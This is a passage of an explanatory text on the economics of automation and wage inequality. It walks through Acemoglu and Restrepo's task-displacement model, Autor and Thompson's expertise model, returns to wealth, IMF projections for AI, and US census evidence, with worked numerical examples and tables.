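The *Supplement to "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality"* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) sets out the mathematics of a more general model with many groups of workers, many industries and many tasks. Workers are grouped by characteristics such as education, age and sex. Each group can do each task at some speed, and machines can also do some tasks.

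Employers assign each task to the worker or machine that does it at the lowest cost. For example, a warehouse worker who earns 20 dollars an hour and packs 40 boxes in that time costs 50 cents a box. A technician who earns 36 dollars an hour and packs 48 costs 75 cents a box, and a machine costs 55 cents. The warehouse worker gets the task even though the technician is faster, because the technician's time is worth more in other tasks. Economists call this comparative advantage. If the machine's cost then falls to 45 cents a box, the firm automates the task and cuts its packing costs by 10 percent.

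A group's task share is the part of all the economy's tasks that it performs, with an adjustment for how well it does each one. The group's wage is then

wage = (output ÷ the group's hours)^(1/λ) × (its productivity)^((λ−1)/λ) × (its task share)^(1/λ)

This formula has the same form as the race model's for high-school workers, with λ (lambda) in place of σ and the task share added. Better tools for graduates affect other workers' pay only by raising output, which helps everyone. Automation also raises output, but it cuts the task share of the people who used to do the work, so their pay can fall.

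The parameter λ measures how easily firms can substitute one task for another. If packing becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to other tasks, firms use λ per cent less of it relative to those tasks. When λ is low, firms need tasks in nearly fixed proportions, as a carmaker needs doors, engines and paint.

### The wage equation

Acemoglu and Restrepo are mostly interested in changes. For small changes in technology, and with each group's hours held fixed, the formula becomes

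wage change = (1/λ) × output growth − (1/λ) × task displacement + (1/λ) × industry shifts + ((λ−1)/λ) × growth in the group's own productivity

where every change is in logarithms, or roughly in per cent.

Output growth includes the productivity effect, which is the rise in demand for all labour when automation makes production cheaper. Output growth is the same for every group, so it cancels out when two groups are compared. A study that compares groups can therefore show that automation lowered one group's pay relative to another's, but a figure for output growth is needed to determine whether that group became poorer.

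Task displacement is the share of a group's tasks that automation takes over. The displaced workers must find other work, and employers will hire all of them only at a lower wage. Other things equal, the percentage cut in the group's pay is about 1/λ times its task displacement. A group that loses a tenth of its tasks therefore loses about a tenth of its pay if λ is 1, and about a fifth if λ is 0.5, because firms then have less use for extra hours on the remaining tasks.

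The term for industry shifts covers changes in what people buy. If automation makes cars cheaper and buyers respond by spending a larger part of their income on cars, the remaining car workers gain. If buyers spend the savings on restaurant meals instead, cooks and waiters gain. These shifts affect each group in proportion to how much of its earnings comes from each industry.

The last term covers tools that make a group better at the tasks it keeps. Its sign depends on λ. When a group becomes 10 per cent more productive, its relative pay rises by 5 per cent if λ is 2. If λ is 0.5, its relative pay falls by 10 per cent, because customers want little more of what the group makes and firms need fewer of its hours. The term is zero when λ is 1.

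### Measuring displacement

No statistical office counts the tasks that machines have taken over. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer the number from each industry's labour share, because a task that moves from a person to a machine moves its income too. They assume that firms automate only routine tasks, and that within an industry they do so at the same rate for every group. Displacement is then the sum over industries of

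(share of the group's earnings from the industry) × (its relative specialisation in routine jobs there) × (the fall in the industry's labour share due to automation)

Relative specialisation compares the share of a group's wages that comes from routine jobs with the same share for all workers in the industry. If routine jobs account for 40 per cent of all manufacturing wages and 60 per cent of one group's, the group's relative specialisation in manufacturing is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5.

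The sum uses the proportional fall in the labour share, measured in logarithms, so a drop from 60 to 49 per cent of income enters as 0.20, not as 11 percentage points. When λ is not 1, the formula also divides by a correction that depends on λ, the labour share and the cost savings.

An industry's labour share can fall for reasons other than automation. A company with few competitors may raise its prices and keep the extra income as profit. Wages may also change relative to the cost of capital, which alters how much firms spend on each. Acemoglu and Restrepo subtract estimates of these effects to isolate the part due to automation, so errors in the estimates cause errors in their measure of displacement.

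### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, group A earns most of its pay in manufacturing, where machines spread quickly, and does a lot of routine work. Group B works mainly in services and does little routine work. Other groups make up the rest of the workforce.

| | Manufacturing | Services | Total displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in labour share due to automation | 0.20 | 0.05 | |
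| Group A: share of earnings | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Group A: specialisation in routine jobs | 1.5 | 1.0 | |
| Group A: displacement | 0.6 × 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.18 | 0.4 × 1.0 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Group B: share of earnings | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| Group B: specialisation in routine jobs | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Group B: displacement | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0225 | 0.0325 |

Suppose λ is 1, output grows by 0.10 and there are no industry shifts. Group A's log wage changes by 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, a pay cut of about 9.5 per cent. Group B's changes by 0.10 − 0.0325 = +0.0675, a rise of about 7 per cent. The technology raises output but widens the gap between the groups' log wages by 0.1675.

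Uneven automation between industries accounts for more than half of that gap. If manufacturing pays a fifth of all wages, the average worker's displacement is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08. If the same amount of automation had spread evenly, with the labour share falling by 0.08 in both industries, displacement would have been 0.104 for group A and 0.04 for group B. The gap would have widened by only 0.064, and group A's pay would have stayed almost level. The rest of the gap comes from group A doing more routine work, which would expose it to automation even if every industry automated at the same pace.

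### Small savings and large shifts in pay

A machine that is 1 per cent cheaper than a worker takes over the task just as completely as one that is 50 per cent cheaper. The worker's loss depends on how many tasks move, whereas the gain in productivity depends on how many tasks move and how much each move saves:

productivity gain = labour's share of income × average displacement × average cost saving

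If labour receives 60 per cent of income in the example, output growth of 0.10 requires the machines to cost about 25 per cent less than the workers they replace. The productivity gain is then 0.6 × 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.012, or 1.2 per cent. Output grows by much more than that because firms also buy a lot more machinery, which has to be paid for. The average wage rises by 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02, or 2 per cent.

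If the machines are instead barely cheaper than the workers, productivity does not grow, output grows by 0.08 and the average wage stays the same. Group A's log wage falls by 0.12 and group B's rises by 0.0475. The gap widens by exactly as much as before, but there is no productivity gain to compensate group A from.

Technology of this second kind is called "so-so automation". The robotics news site Robohub lists self-checkout machines and call-centre systems among the devices that have widened pay gaps. In the working-paper version of their study, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) argue that so-so automation explains why large changes in American inequality came with modest productivity gains. They attribute 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to displacement.

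The formula also implies that the average wage in the model cannot fall if the price of machines does not change, because firms automate only where it saves money and competition makes them pass the savings on. Automation can therefore hurt some groups badly, but other workers must gain at least as much in total.

### Ripple effects

So far, group A alone has borne the loss from automation. In practice, displaced machine operators may apply for jobs driving vans or stocking shelves. Because their wages have fallen, employers give them some of the tasks that existing workers did. Pay then falls for the existing workers too, even though their own jobs have not been automated, and this spread of wage losses is called the ripple effect.

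Acemoglu and Restrepo use a table of numbers, the propagation matrix, in which each entry gives the effect of one group's displacement on another group's wage. Each row adds up to less than 1 because firms also move some tasks from machines back to workers when wages fall.

Suppose that in the example each group keeps 0.7 of the effect of its own displacement and passes 0.2 to the other group. Output growth now counts for 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 of its former value. Group A's log wage changes by 0.9 × 0.10 − (0.7 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.0325) = −0.057, and group B's by 0.9 × 0.10 − (0.2 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.0325) = +0.027. Group A loses a little over half as much as before, group B's gain falls by more than half, and the gap between them halves. How much of the effect a group passes on depends on how similar the groups' skills are. If group A could do none of group B's work, it would bear the whole loss itself.

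### What the model assumes

The model has no unemployment. Every group supplies a fixed number of hours, and its wage falls until employers want all those hours. Many workers cannot or will not take such a cut, for example because of a minimum wage or a union contract. If group A's pay could not fall, and output still grew by 0.10, employers would cut its hours by about 10 per cent instead. Some of the harm would then be lost jobs, which the wage equation does not include. The model also assumes competitive pay, without the rents that the same economists added in their later work on automation.

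The assumption that firms can automate only routine tasks suited the period it described. Autor and colleagues wrote in 2003 that flexible and creative tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization", because programmers had to know the rules of a task before they could automate it. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". In a footnote, they described neural networks, the technology behind today's generative AI, as software still under development that had so far played little part in the computer revolution. They listed legal writing and medical diagnosis among the tasks that computers would strongly complement.

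Generative AI does not need written rules, so it can do parts of many tasks on that list. The wage equation still holds, because it depends only on which tasks have moved from which people, but the measure of displacement fails because it assigns the losses to whoever does routine work. Suppose AI lowers the labour share in services by 0.10 by taking over analysis and writing, and group B's specialisation in those tasks is 1.5 against 0.5 for group A. With the same earnings shares as before, group B's displacement is 0.9 × 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.135 and group A's is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.02. A calculation based on routine jobs would give 0.045 for group B and 0.04 for group A, and miss most of the widening of the pay gap in favour of group A.

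A researcher could replace routine jobs with AI exposure in the formula, but exposure covers both tasks that AI could take over and tasks it could speed up. A task that AI takes over reduces the group's task share and lowers its relative pay. A task that AI speeds up stays with the worker and enters the equation through the group's own productivity, where it can raise or lower relative pay depending on λ. Pay in two occupations with the same exposure score can therefore move in opposite directions. Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought* describes a review by David Autor, one of the economists behind the routine-task idea, whose title ends with "vast uncertainty" and which follows the field from the education race through task models to automation.

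## Other models: when automation narrows pay gaps, moves jobs between sectors or enriches owners

In the task model, a group's relative pay falls in proportion to the tasks it loses. American wage records do not fit this neatly, because occupations full of routine tasks have shrunk for four decades while pay in many of them has risen. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) explain the mismatch by whether the lost tasks were harder or easier than those that remained.

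### Expertise

Their model ranks tasks by the expertise they need. A worker can do any task up to their level and none above it. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and whoever takes the job must do everything in the bundle that machines do not. The hardest remaining task therefore determines how many people can compete for the job. Every job contains some simple tasks, such as greeting customers, that almost anyone can do and machines cannot.

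In this model, tasks run from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), and machines take over the easiest first. If an occupation's hardest task is at 0.6 and machines reach 0.5, the workers spend more time on the hard part of the job and produce more. Their pay rises, and they face no new competitors because the job still requires expertise of 0.6. When machines reach 0.6, anyone can do the job, so employment in it jumps and pay drops at once to the level of unskilled work. The newcomers gain a little and the former experts lose a lot, which narrows the gap between them. Automation always raises output in this model, but it also always makes somebody worse off.

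Computers took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and were left with counting, stocking and weighing. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million while their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. The number of inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, so by 2018 accounting clerks earned 46 per cent more. MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* quotes Thompson on a similar case, in which satellite navigation made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets much less valuable, leading to lower pay and many more drivers.

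### The test on American occupations

Autor and Thompson tested the idea beyond a few cases by measuring the expertise each task requires. They used the rarity of the words in official job descriptions, reasoning that specialists coin terms outsiders seldom meet. "Luminance", for example, is almost 1,000 times rarer than "color". They then compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018, matching tasks by meaning, to find which tasks had been removed, kept or added in each of 303 occupations.

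Pay rose by about 18 per cent for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's expertise, while employment fell by about 5 per cent for each tenth of a standard deviation. Separately, an occupation with 10 per cent more tasks had about 3 per cent higher pay and 14 per cent higher employment. Changes in expertise explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in wage growth that the other variables left unexplained, so expertise is one influence on pay among many.

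These are correlations, and something else could have raised both expertise and pay. Autor and Thompson therefore calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Expertise would have fallen in 127 occupations and risen in 173. Actual relative pay fell in the first group and rose in the second.

The evidence on employment is weaker. The predicted change in expertise had no detectable effect on employment when all occupations were included. A strong effect appeared only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations where employment had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators and lathe operators. The model cannot account for such cases because it assumes that every job keeps some tasks that no machine can do. Dropping these occupations is consistent with the model, but it excludes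 some of the workers whom automation hurt most.

The data also do not clearly show whether the same accounting clerks earned more or whether the lower-paid ones left. If they left for worse jobs, the higher average pay would hide their losses. Still, the theory gives another reason why pay can diverge between jobs equally exposed to AI. AI may do the easy tasks in one job and the hard tasks in the other. Experiments have since tested whether generative AI helps novices or experts more.

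### Demand and the movement of jobs between sectors

Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason why accounting clerks became scarcer. Businesses may need only so much bookkeeping, so clerks who work faster leave less for others to do. Their model excludes this by assuming that buyers purchase much more when prices fall.

Economists measure that response with the price elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), which is roughly the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose a new technology doubles productivity in a sector and the price halves. Buyers then purchase 2^ε times as much, and each unit takes half the labour, so the labour the sector needs changes by a factor of

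2^ε ÷ 2 = 2^(ε−1)

The sector needs 29 per cent less labour if ε is 0.5, the same amount if ε is 1, and 41 per cent more if ε is 1.5. The same technology can therefore cut jobs in one sector and create them in another.

When labour productivity doubles, the price halves only if labour is the sector's only cost and firms pass on the whole saving. If wages make up half of costs and the other costs stay the same, the price falls by only a quarter. With an elasticity ε of 1.5, buyers then purchase 1.54 times as much and the sector needs only 0.77 times as much labour. Elasticity would have to exceed about 2.4 for employment to grow. Whether employment grows also depends on how many people already own the product, since a family without a car may respond to a price cut much more than a family with two.

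In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol argued that workers who leave a sector would end up in services where productivity barely grows. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did two centuries ago, and much the same is true of nursing and teaching.

Suppose 50 factory workers make 50 goods, 50 carers provide 50 units of care, and people want the two in equal amounts. If factory productivity doubles, about 33 factory workers can make 67 goods and 67 carers can provide 67 units of care. Everyone consumes a third more, and 17 workers have moved into care, where productivity has not changed. If workers can switch jobs freely, carers must earn as much as factory workers, so their pay rises too and care becomes twice as expensive relative to goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

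This is a hopeful account of inequality, because pay in the slow sector keeps up with pay in the fast one. But that depends on workers moving freely between sectors. If displaced workers can do only care work, the ripple effect lowers pay there instead.

### What the growing jobs pay

Autor and Thompson's figures show which American occupations gained employment between 1980 and 2018 and what those jobs paid. Because the figures cover occupations rather than industries, they match Baumol's sectors only loosely.

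| Occupation group | Share of employment, 1980 | Change in share per decade (percentage points) | Average hourly pay, 1980 | Real pay growth per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and executives | 12.6% | +1.1 | $22.20 | 9% |
| Professionals (including financial and advertising sales) | 16.0% | +1.7 | $20.30 | 7% |
| Production workers | 16.6% | −2.1 | $15.60 | 0% |
| Clerical workers | 16.2% | −1.0 | $13.90 | 4% |
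| Health aides and dental assistants | 1.5% | +0.4 | $10.30 | 5% |
| Personal service workers | 4.3% | +0.6 | $9.20 | 4% |

Jobs grew at both ends of the pay scale, so displaced workers' pay depended heavily on which end they could move to. Personal service workers earned about 41 per cent less than production workers in 1980. Their pay then grew while production workers' pay did not, as Baumol's account implies, but by 2018 they still earned roughly 30 per cent less. A machine operator who moved to a restaurant kitchen would typically have taken a large pay cut, while one who retrained as an accountant could have gained. The table cannot show what happened to any individual, because the mix of people in each group also changed.

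Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told a panel that AI would create service jobs too, generated by people who gain from the investment boom, and that the net effect on employment would be positive (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). But she added that "services don't pay a lot", and gave the example of young people who would once have gone into routine professional jobs but now serve coffee. Her remark fits the lower rows of the table, though she gave no wage figures.

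### Returns to wealth

Wages are only part of income, and automation also pays the owners of machines. In the task model, the average wage cannot fall if the cost of using machines stays the same. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) let that cost change in *Uneven Growth*.

Standard growth models assume that people save more whenever the return on wealth rises above a fixed rate, which reflects how impatient they are to spend. Their extra saving pays for more machines until the return falls back to that rate. In the long run, owners earn the same return as before and workers receive all the gains in productivity. Moll and colleagues instead assume that fortunes sometimes disappear, through bad investments, for example, or heirs who spend everything. People must keep rebuilding wealth from their wages, and they do so on a larger scale only if the return stays higher. The long-run return is then

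return = ρ + p × σ × (capital's share of net income)

where ρ (rho) measures impatience, p is the yearly chance of losing a fortune, and σ (sigma) measures how reluctant people are to postpone spending. With their values of 4.5 per cent for p and 2 for σ, a rise of 10 percentage points in capital's share raises the return by 0.9 points. Automation raises capital's share, so it raises the return permanently.

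Workers pay for this through a simple accounting rule:

productivity gain = (labour share × wage growth) + (capital share × growth in the cost of using capital)

Suppose productivity rises by 2.5 per cent, capital's share is 34.5 per cent and the cost of using capital rises by 10 per cent. Owners then receive 0.345 × 10 = 3.45 per cent, which is more than the 2.5 per cent gain, so the average wage falls by about 1.5 per cent.

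Moll and colleagues simulated the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. They assumed automation caused the entire fall in the labour share up to 2014, and that machines cost 30 per cent less than the workers they replaced. In the simulation, real wages eventually fall by 10 per cent at the 25th percentile and rise by 7 per cent at the 95th. Total income falls by 5 to 10 per cent in the lower half of the distribution and barely changes between the 50th and 80th percentiles. It rises by about 20 per cent for households just inside the top 1 per cent and by 55 per cent for the top 0.1 per cent. Poorer households gain little from higher returns because they own few assets and keep them in safe forms such as bonds.

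The result depends heavily on how savings respond. If the supply of capital is perfectly elastic, as in the standard model, the same automation raises incomes by 10 to 18 per cent at every level and inequality barely changes. Moll and colleagues support their version with an estimate that the return to wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, even though interest rates on safe government debt have fallen.

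Their simulation probably overstates the effect of automation, since rising profit margins may also have lowered the labour share. Top incomes also grow far more slowly in the simulation than they did in reality, and it leaves out much of the growth in top salaries. In their tax and national accounts data, capital income makes up 30 to 70 per cent of income growth at the very top, depending on the data set and on how one classifies the profits of owner-run businesses.

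### When a smaller labour share means higher pay

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about average pay. They start from an identity:

hourly wage = labour share × output per hour

If the labour share falls from 60 to 54 per cent, the average wage still rises as long as output per hour grows by more than 11 per cent. Automation lowers the labour share and raises output, and Autor and Kausik ask which effect is larger. They prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest average wage depends only on capital per hour of labour. If the actual labour share is above that wage-maximising share, more automation raises the average wage.

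A simple production function shows the trade-off. Suppose output per hour is k^(1−s), where k is capital per hour and s is the labour share, so the average hourly wage is s × k^(1−s). If k is 10, automation that lowers s from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the wage from 1.51 to 1.58. The wage peaks at 1.60 when s is 0.43, and further automation lowers it, to 1.50 when s is 0.3.

Autor and Kausik fitted a more flexible version to data from the United States (1954 to 2019) and eleven other rich countries: Japan, Britain and nine EU members (1995 to 2020 or 2021). They estimate that the labour share is above its wage-maximising level in all twelve. They estimate that a 1 per cent fall in the American share (from 60 to 59.4 per cent, say) would raise the average wage by 2.4 per cent, and they attribute about 16 per cent of American wage growth over the period to the falling share. In the other countries the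 share rose slightly, which they estimate held wages back by an amount equal to about 6 per cent of their actual growth. The estimates for these eleven countries are much less certain, because Autor and Kausik had to pool short data series and the standard error of the key parameter is almost as large as the estimate.

The American figure is hard to reconcile with the simulation by Moll and colleagues. If a 1 per cent fall in the labour share raises wages by 2.4 per cent, it must raise output per hour by about 3.4 per cent with no extra capital. In the simulation, the same fall raises productivity by only about 0.2 per cent. The main difference between the two papers is therefore how much more a machine produces than the worker it replaces. Acemoglu and Restrepo's account of modest productivity gains since 1980 is closer to the smaller figure.

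The formula's result also depends on the units used to measure capital. In the simple example, doubling the size of the unit changes k from 10 to 5 and raises the wage-maximising labour share from 0.43 to 0.62, although nothing in the economy has changed. The calculation is consistent only if the formula's productivity term changes with the labour share, but Autor and Kausik treat that term as independent of the share. Their claim that the labour share is too high in every country is therefore less secure than the small margin of error for the United States suggests.

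They also assume competition. If the labour share falls because dominant companies raise prices or hold down pay, they would expect wages to fall as well.

Most workers' pay may fall even if the average wage rises. Suppose 100 workers earn $20 an hour, and automation then cuts the pay of 80 of them to $18 and raises the pay of the other 20 to $34. The average rises by 6 per cent, to $21.20, but four workers in five earn less. Autor and Kausik say wages may fall in some sectors, and that a falling labour share increases inequality of income and wealth because few people own much capital. They cite Norway, which invests its oil profits in a public fund, as a country that has spread capital income widely.

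### Workers who build AI

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* models AI as something people have to build, whereas most models treat machines as something firms buy. Workers' pay depends on their part in building it. Some workers, such as software architects, help build AI and also work alongside it in other industries. Employers in AI and in those industries compete for them, so their pay grows faster than the economy. Nurses and managers neither build AI nor lose their work to it, and their pay grows in line with the economy. Workers whose tasks AI can do, such as translators and customer service staff, can earn no more than the price of AI that does the same work. Similarly, the price of computing capped pay for routine tasks in the 2003 model by Autor, Levy and Murnane.

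In one of the paper's examples, replaceable workers and builders contribute equally to making AI. The two groups earn the same when AI first becomes worth using, at a productivity of 2 on the paper's scale. Builders earn 2.25 times as much as replaceable workers when productivity reaches 3, and three times as much at about 3.5, when AI has taken over all the replaceable work outside the AI industry. After that, everyone's pay grows at the same rate, so builders continue to earn three times as much.

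Retraining does not narrow this gap during the transition. If some replaceable workers become builders, AI becomes cheaper to make, so its price falls, and so does the pay of the remaining replaceable workers. The ratio of the two wages stays the same, although more people earn the higher one. A monopoly in AI would narrow the wage gap by keeping the price of AI high, but total output would be lower.

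These results depend on the assumption that AI replaces some workers perfectly. The model also has no unemployment and, under competition, no owners who collect profits, so it leaves out the channel that Moll and colleagues consider most important.

### Projections for AI

In the IMF staff paper *AI Adoption and Inequality*, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) adapted the model by Moll and colleagues to AI. They used survey data on 28,588 British employees from 2016 to 2020 and defined exposed occupations as those most exposed to AI that together covered 30 per cent of all hours worked. About 60 per cent of workers at the 90th percentile of income were in these occupations, against 15 per cent at the 10th. The highest earners also owned the most wealth and held more of it in company shares and other risky assets with high returns.

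The table compares the model's projection for AI with its results for the earlier automation of routine work. Inequality is measured with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 100 when one person has everything.

| Change in Gini coefficient (points) | Routine automation | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | +2.05 | −1.73 |
| Wealth | +6.89 | +7.18 |

In this projection, AI narrows wage gaps because it takes over some of high earners' tasks and raises productivity enough to lift low wages. It widens wealth gaps because the same high earners receive higher returns on their assets. When Rockall and colleagues modelled AI as helping well-paid workers with their tasks as well as replacing them, high wages fell less and low earners gained less or even lost. Wage inequality then fell less or not at all, but wealth inequality still rose markedly.

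The paper assumes that the AI shock is exactly as large as the earlier wave of automation. The direction of the wage result also depends on treating exposure to AI as replacement by it. The finding on wealth is more robust within the model, but it depends on the assumption that extra saving cannot bring the return on capital back down.

Rockall and colleagues also tested a 15 per cent tax on capital in a version of their model where firms choose how much AI to adopt. The tax lowers the wage Gini by 3.4 points and the wealth Gini by 3.7 after redistribution. It also cuts output by 26.9 per cent and average wages by 11.8 per cent, because firms adopt less AI. These losses are nearly twice as large as for the earlier automation, since replacing highly paid work saves more money.

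Georgieva, who leads the IMF, also warned in The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026) that AI could tilt the economy towards capital and away from labour. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), she estimated that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. That would leave the world economy about 5 per cent larger than otherwise, but the estimate does not show who would receive the gains.

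The gains may also differ between countries. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, modelled the world economy using each country's exposure to AI, readiness to use it, and access to data and computing technology. They projected that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Low-income countries may therefore fall further behind, even if they avoid some of the displacement.

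## National wage records: how much of past inequality automation explains

Projections for AI often use the earlier automation of routine work as a benchmark, so it matters how much that automation affected pay. The most detailed national estimates come from the United States, where the census records workers' wages, schooling and occupations.

### Pay in 500 groups of workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo published the best-known estimate in 2022. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. Using the 1980 census and the fall in the labour share of 49 industries, they calculated each group's task displacement up to 2016 and compared it with the change in the group's real hourly pay.

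Groups of workers that lost more tasks to automation fell further behind in wages. From this comparison, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement explains 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the wage structure, depending on what else they controlled for. The older idea that technology makes educated workers more productive accounted for about 10 per cent.

In their later paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo repeated the comparison with a narrower measure of displacement. The relative pay of a group that lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks fell by about 24 per cent, and displacement alone explained 66 per cent of the variation in wage changes. When they controlled for education, sex and the performance of the industries where each group worked, the pay loss shrank to about 20 per cent and the share explained to 53 per cent. Pay also diverged among groups with the same schooling according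 to how many tasks they had lost, so displacement does not merely reflect the lack of a degree. Workers in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15 to 20 per cent of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost very few.

In 2022 Acemoglu and Restrepo also used the wage equation from their task model to account for productivity and ripple effects, which a comparison between groups leaves out. With these effects included, automation explained 50 per cent of the changes in the wage structure and 80 per cent of the rise in the college premium. They estimated that it cut the real pay of men who had not finished high school by 8.8 per cent and raised productivity by only 3.4 per cent over 36 years, or less than 0.1 per cent a year.

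### Other reasons for a falling labour share

The calculation infers automation from the labour share, which can also fall because of higher profit margins or weaker unions. If some groups' wages fell behind for those reasons, the method would wrongly attribute their losses to automation.

When Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for changes in market power, the decline of unions, and investment in equipment that does not replace workers, the link between displacement and pay held up. They also built a second measure of displacement, which uses only the part of each industry's fall in labour share that is associated with three direct signs of automation: the spread of industrial robots, spending on specialised software, and spending on dedicated machinery. They report that these three explain about half of the differences between industries in how far the labour share changed after 1987.

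The second measure is better, but it is still inferred from 49 industries. An industry that bought many robots may also have faced more imports, and any loss of labour share caused by the imports would then count as automation. The controls for manufacturing employment partly correct for this. The measure also depends on the assumption that, within an industry, automation displaced every group from routine jobs (the third of occupations with the most routine content) at the same rate. If employers kept their older machinists and stopped hiring young ones, the estimates would assign some of the loss to the wrong age groups.

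### Automation and well-paid jobs

In their later work, Acemoglu and Restrepo also considered rents, the pay a worker gets above what they could earn elsewhere. Rents make a job more profitable to automate.

Suppose five workers have the same skills. Three earn $15 an hour in shops and two earn $22 in a unionised plant. The plant automates one of its two jobs, and the worker who held it moves to a shop job at $15. The group's average pay falls by 8 per cent, from $17.80 to $16.40, although neither job's hourly rate has changed. The gap between this group and better-educated workers widens. Within the group, however, pay becomes more equal, because four of the five now earn the same.

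Acemoglu and Restrepo compared changes in pay within each group of workers, from the 5th percentile of the pay scale to the 99th. For each 10 points of task displacement, pay fell by about 16 per cent between the 5th and 40th percentiles and by 25 to 30 per cent between the 70th and 90th. At the 99th percentile the fall was about as small as at the bottom, probably because firms could not automate some of the best-paid jobs. The changes in pay therefore form a U-shape across the pay scale. This pattern remained after controlling for the minimum wage, which might have propped up pay at the bottom.

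The U-shape alone does not prove that the lost jobs paid rents. Plants may pay more because the work is dirty, dangerous or dull, and a worker who leaves such a job loses pay but also escapes those conditions. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a 1977 survey of working conditions to remove pay that seemed to compensate for bad jobs, and the pattern weakened only slightly.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also measured rents without using the U-shape. Their estimates of how much more the automated jobs had paid were 39 per cent from pay differences between industries and occupations, 20 per cent from the wage losses of laid-off workers who found new jobs, and 28 and 45 per cent from two kinds of quit rate. They settled on a central figure of 35 per cent. The quit rates are the most persuasive evidence. People rarely leave a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere, but they have no special reason to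 stay in one whose higher pay only makes up for hardship, and automation moved workers out of jobs that people seldom quit.

The table gives their estimates of what automation did to real pay between 1980 and 2016, with and without the loss of rents.

| Workers | Without lost rents | With lost rents |
|---|---|---|
| Men without a degree | −2.4% | −8.0% |
| Women without a degree | +2.4% | −2.2% |
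| All workers | +4.5% | +0.5% |

The real pay of men without a degree fell by 6.5 per cent, so the model without rents underpredicts the decline and the model with rents slightly overpredicts it. Ripple effects spread the ordinary loss from displacement widely, so the exposed groups bear only about 40 per cent of it. Lost rents do not spread in this way, because a man who leaves a $22 job for a $15 one would compete for the same $15 jobs whatever his old job paid, and he bears the whole $7 loss himself.

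Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52 per cent of the rise in inequality between 500 groups of workers to automation, and lost rents account for about a fifth of that contribution. The 52 per cent does not apply to inequality as a whole. If the gaps between groups made up half of the total rise, automation would account for about a quarter of it. Even that would be too high, because automation narrowed the gaps inside the groups it affected.

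### Why the productivity gain almost disappears

Rents also change automation's effect on productivity. If the machine in the plant costs $20 for each hour of work it replaces, the owner saves $2 an hour by dismissing the worker who earns $22. But the worker's next job is worth only $15 an hour, so the economy has spent $20 on a machine to free labour worth $15. The owner gains $2 an hour and the worker loses $7, a combined loss of $5.

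Two numbers decide how often this happens. One is how much more the automated jobs paid, and the other is how much cheaper the machines are. For each 1 per cent of labour that machines displace, setting ripple effects aside, the two sides of the account are

saving on costs = (1 + extra pay) × cost saving

loss of well-paid work = extra pay

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines cost 30 per cent less than the workers they replace. If the automated jobs paid 35 per cent more than others, the saving is 1.35 × 0.30 = 0.405 and the loss is 0.35, so the loss cancels 86 per cent of the saving. If they paid 20 per cent more, the saving is 0.36 and the loss is 0.20, so the loss cancels 56 per cent. The full calculation, which includes ripple effects, gives 90 and 60 per cent, the two ends of the published range. That leaves a net productivity gain of between 0.3 and 1.3 per cent over the whole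 period, when total productivity grew by about 30 per cent. If the automated jobs had paid 50 per cent more than others, automation would have lowered productivity by about half a per cent.

The 30 per cent saving comes from studies of industrial robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied it to every industry because they had no comparable figures for software or other machines. If the true saving were 50 per cent, lost rents would cancel only about half of the gain in the calculation above. This assumption affects the finding that automation brought almost no gain much more than the finding that it widened gaps between groups.

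### Unions, minimum wages and unemployment

Some economists think technology played a far smaller part. In *Identifying the policy levers generating wage suppression and wage inequality*, a report for the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, Mishel and Bivens (2021) set out to explain why typical pay lagged behind productivity. Between 1979 and 2017, productivity grew 43 percentage points more than the median worker's hourly pay and benefits. Median compensation was $23.15 an hour in 2017, but would have been $33.10 had it kept pace with productivity.

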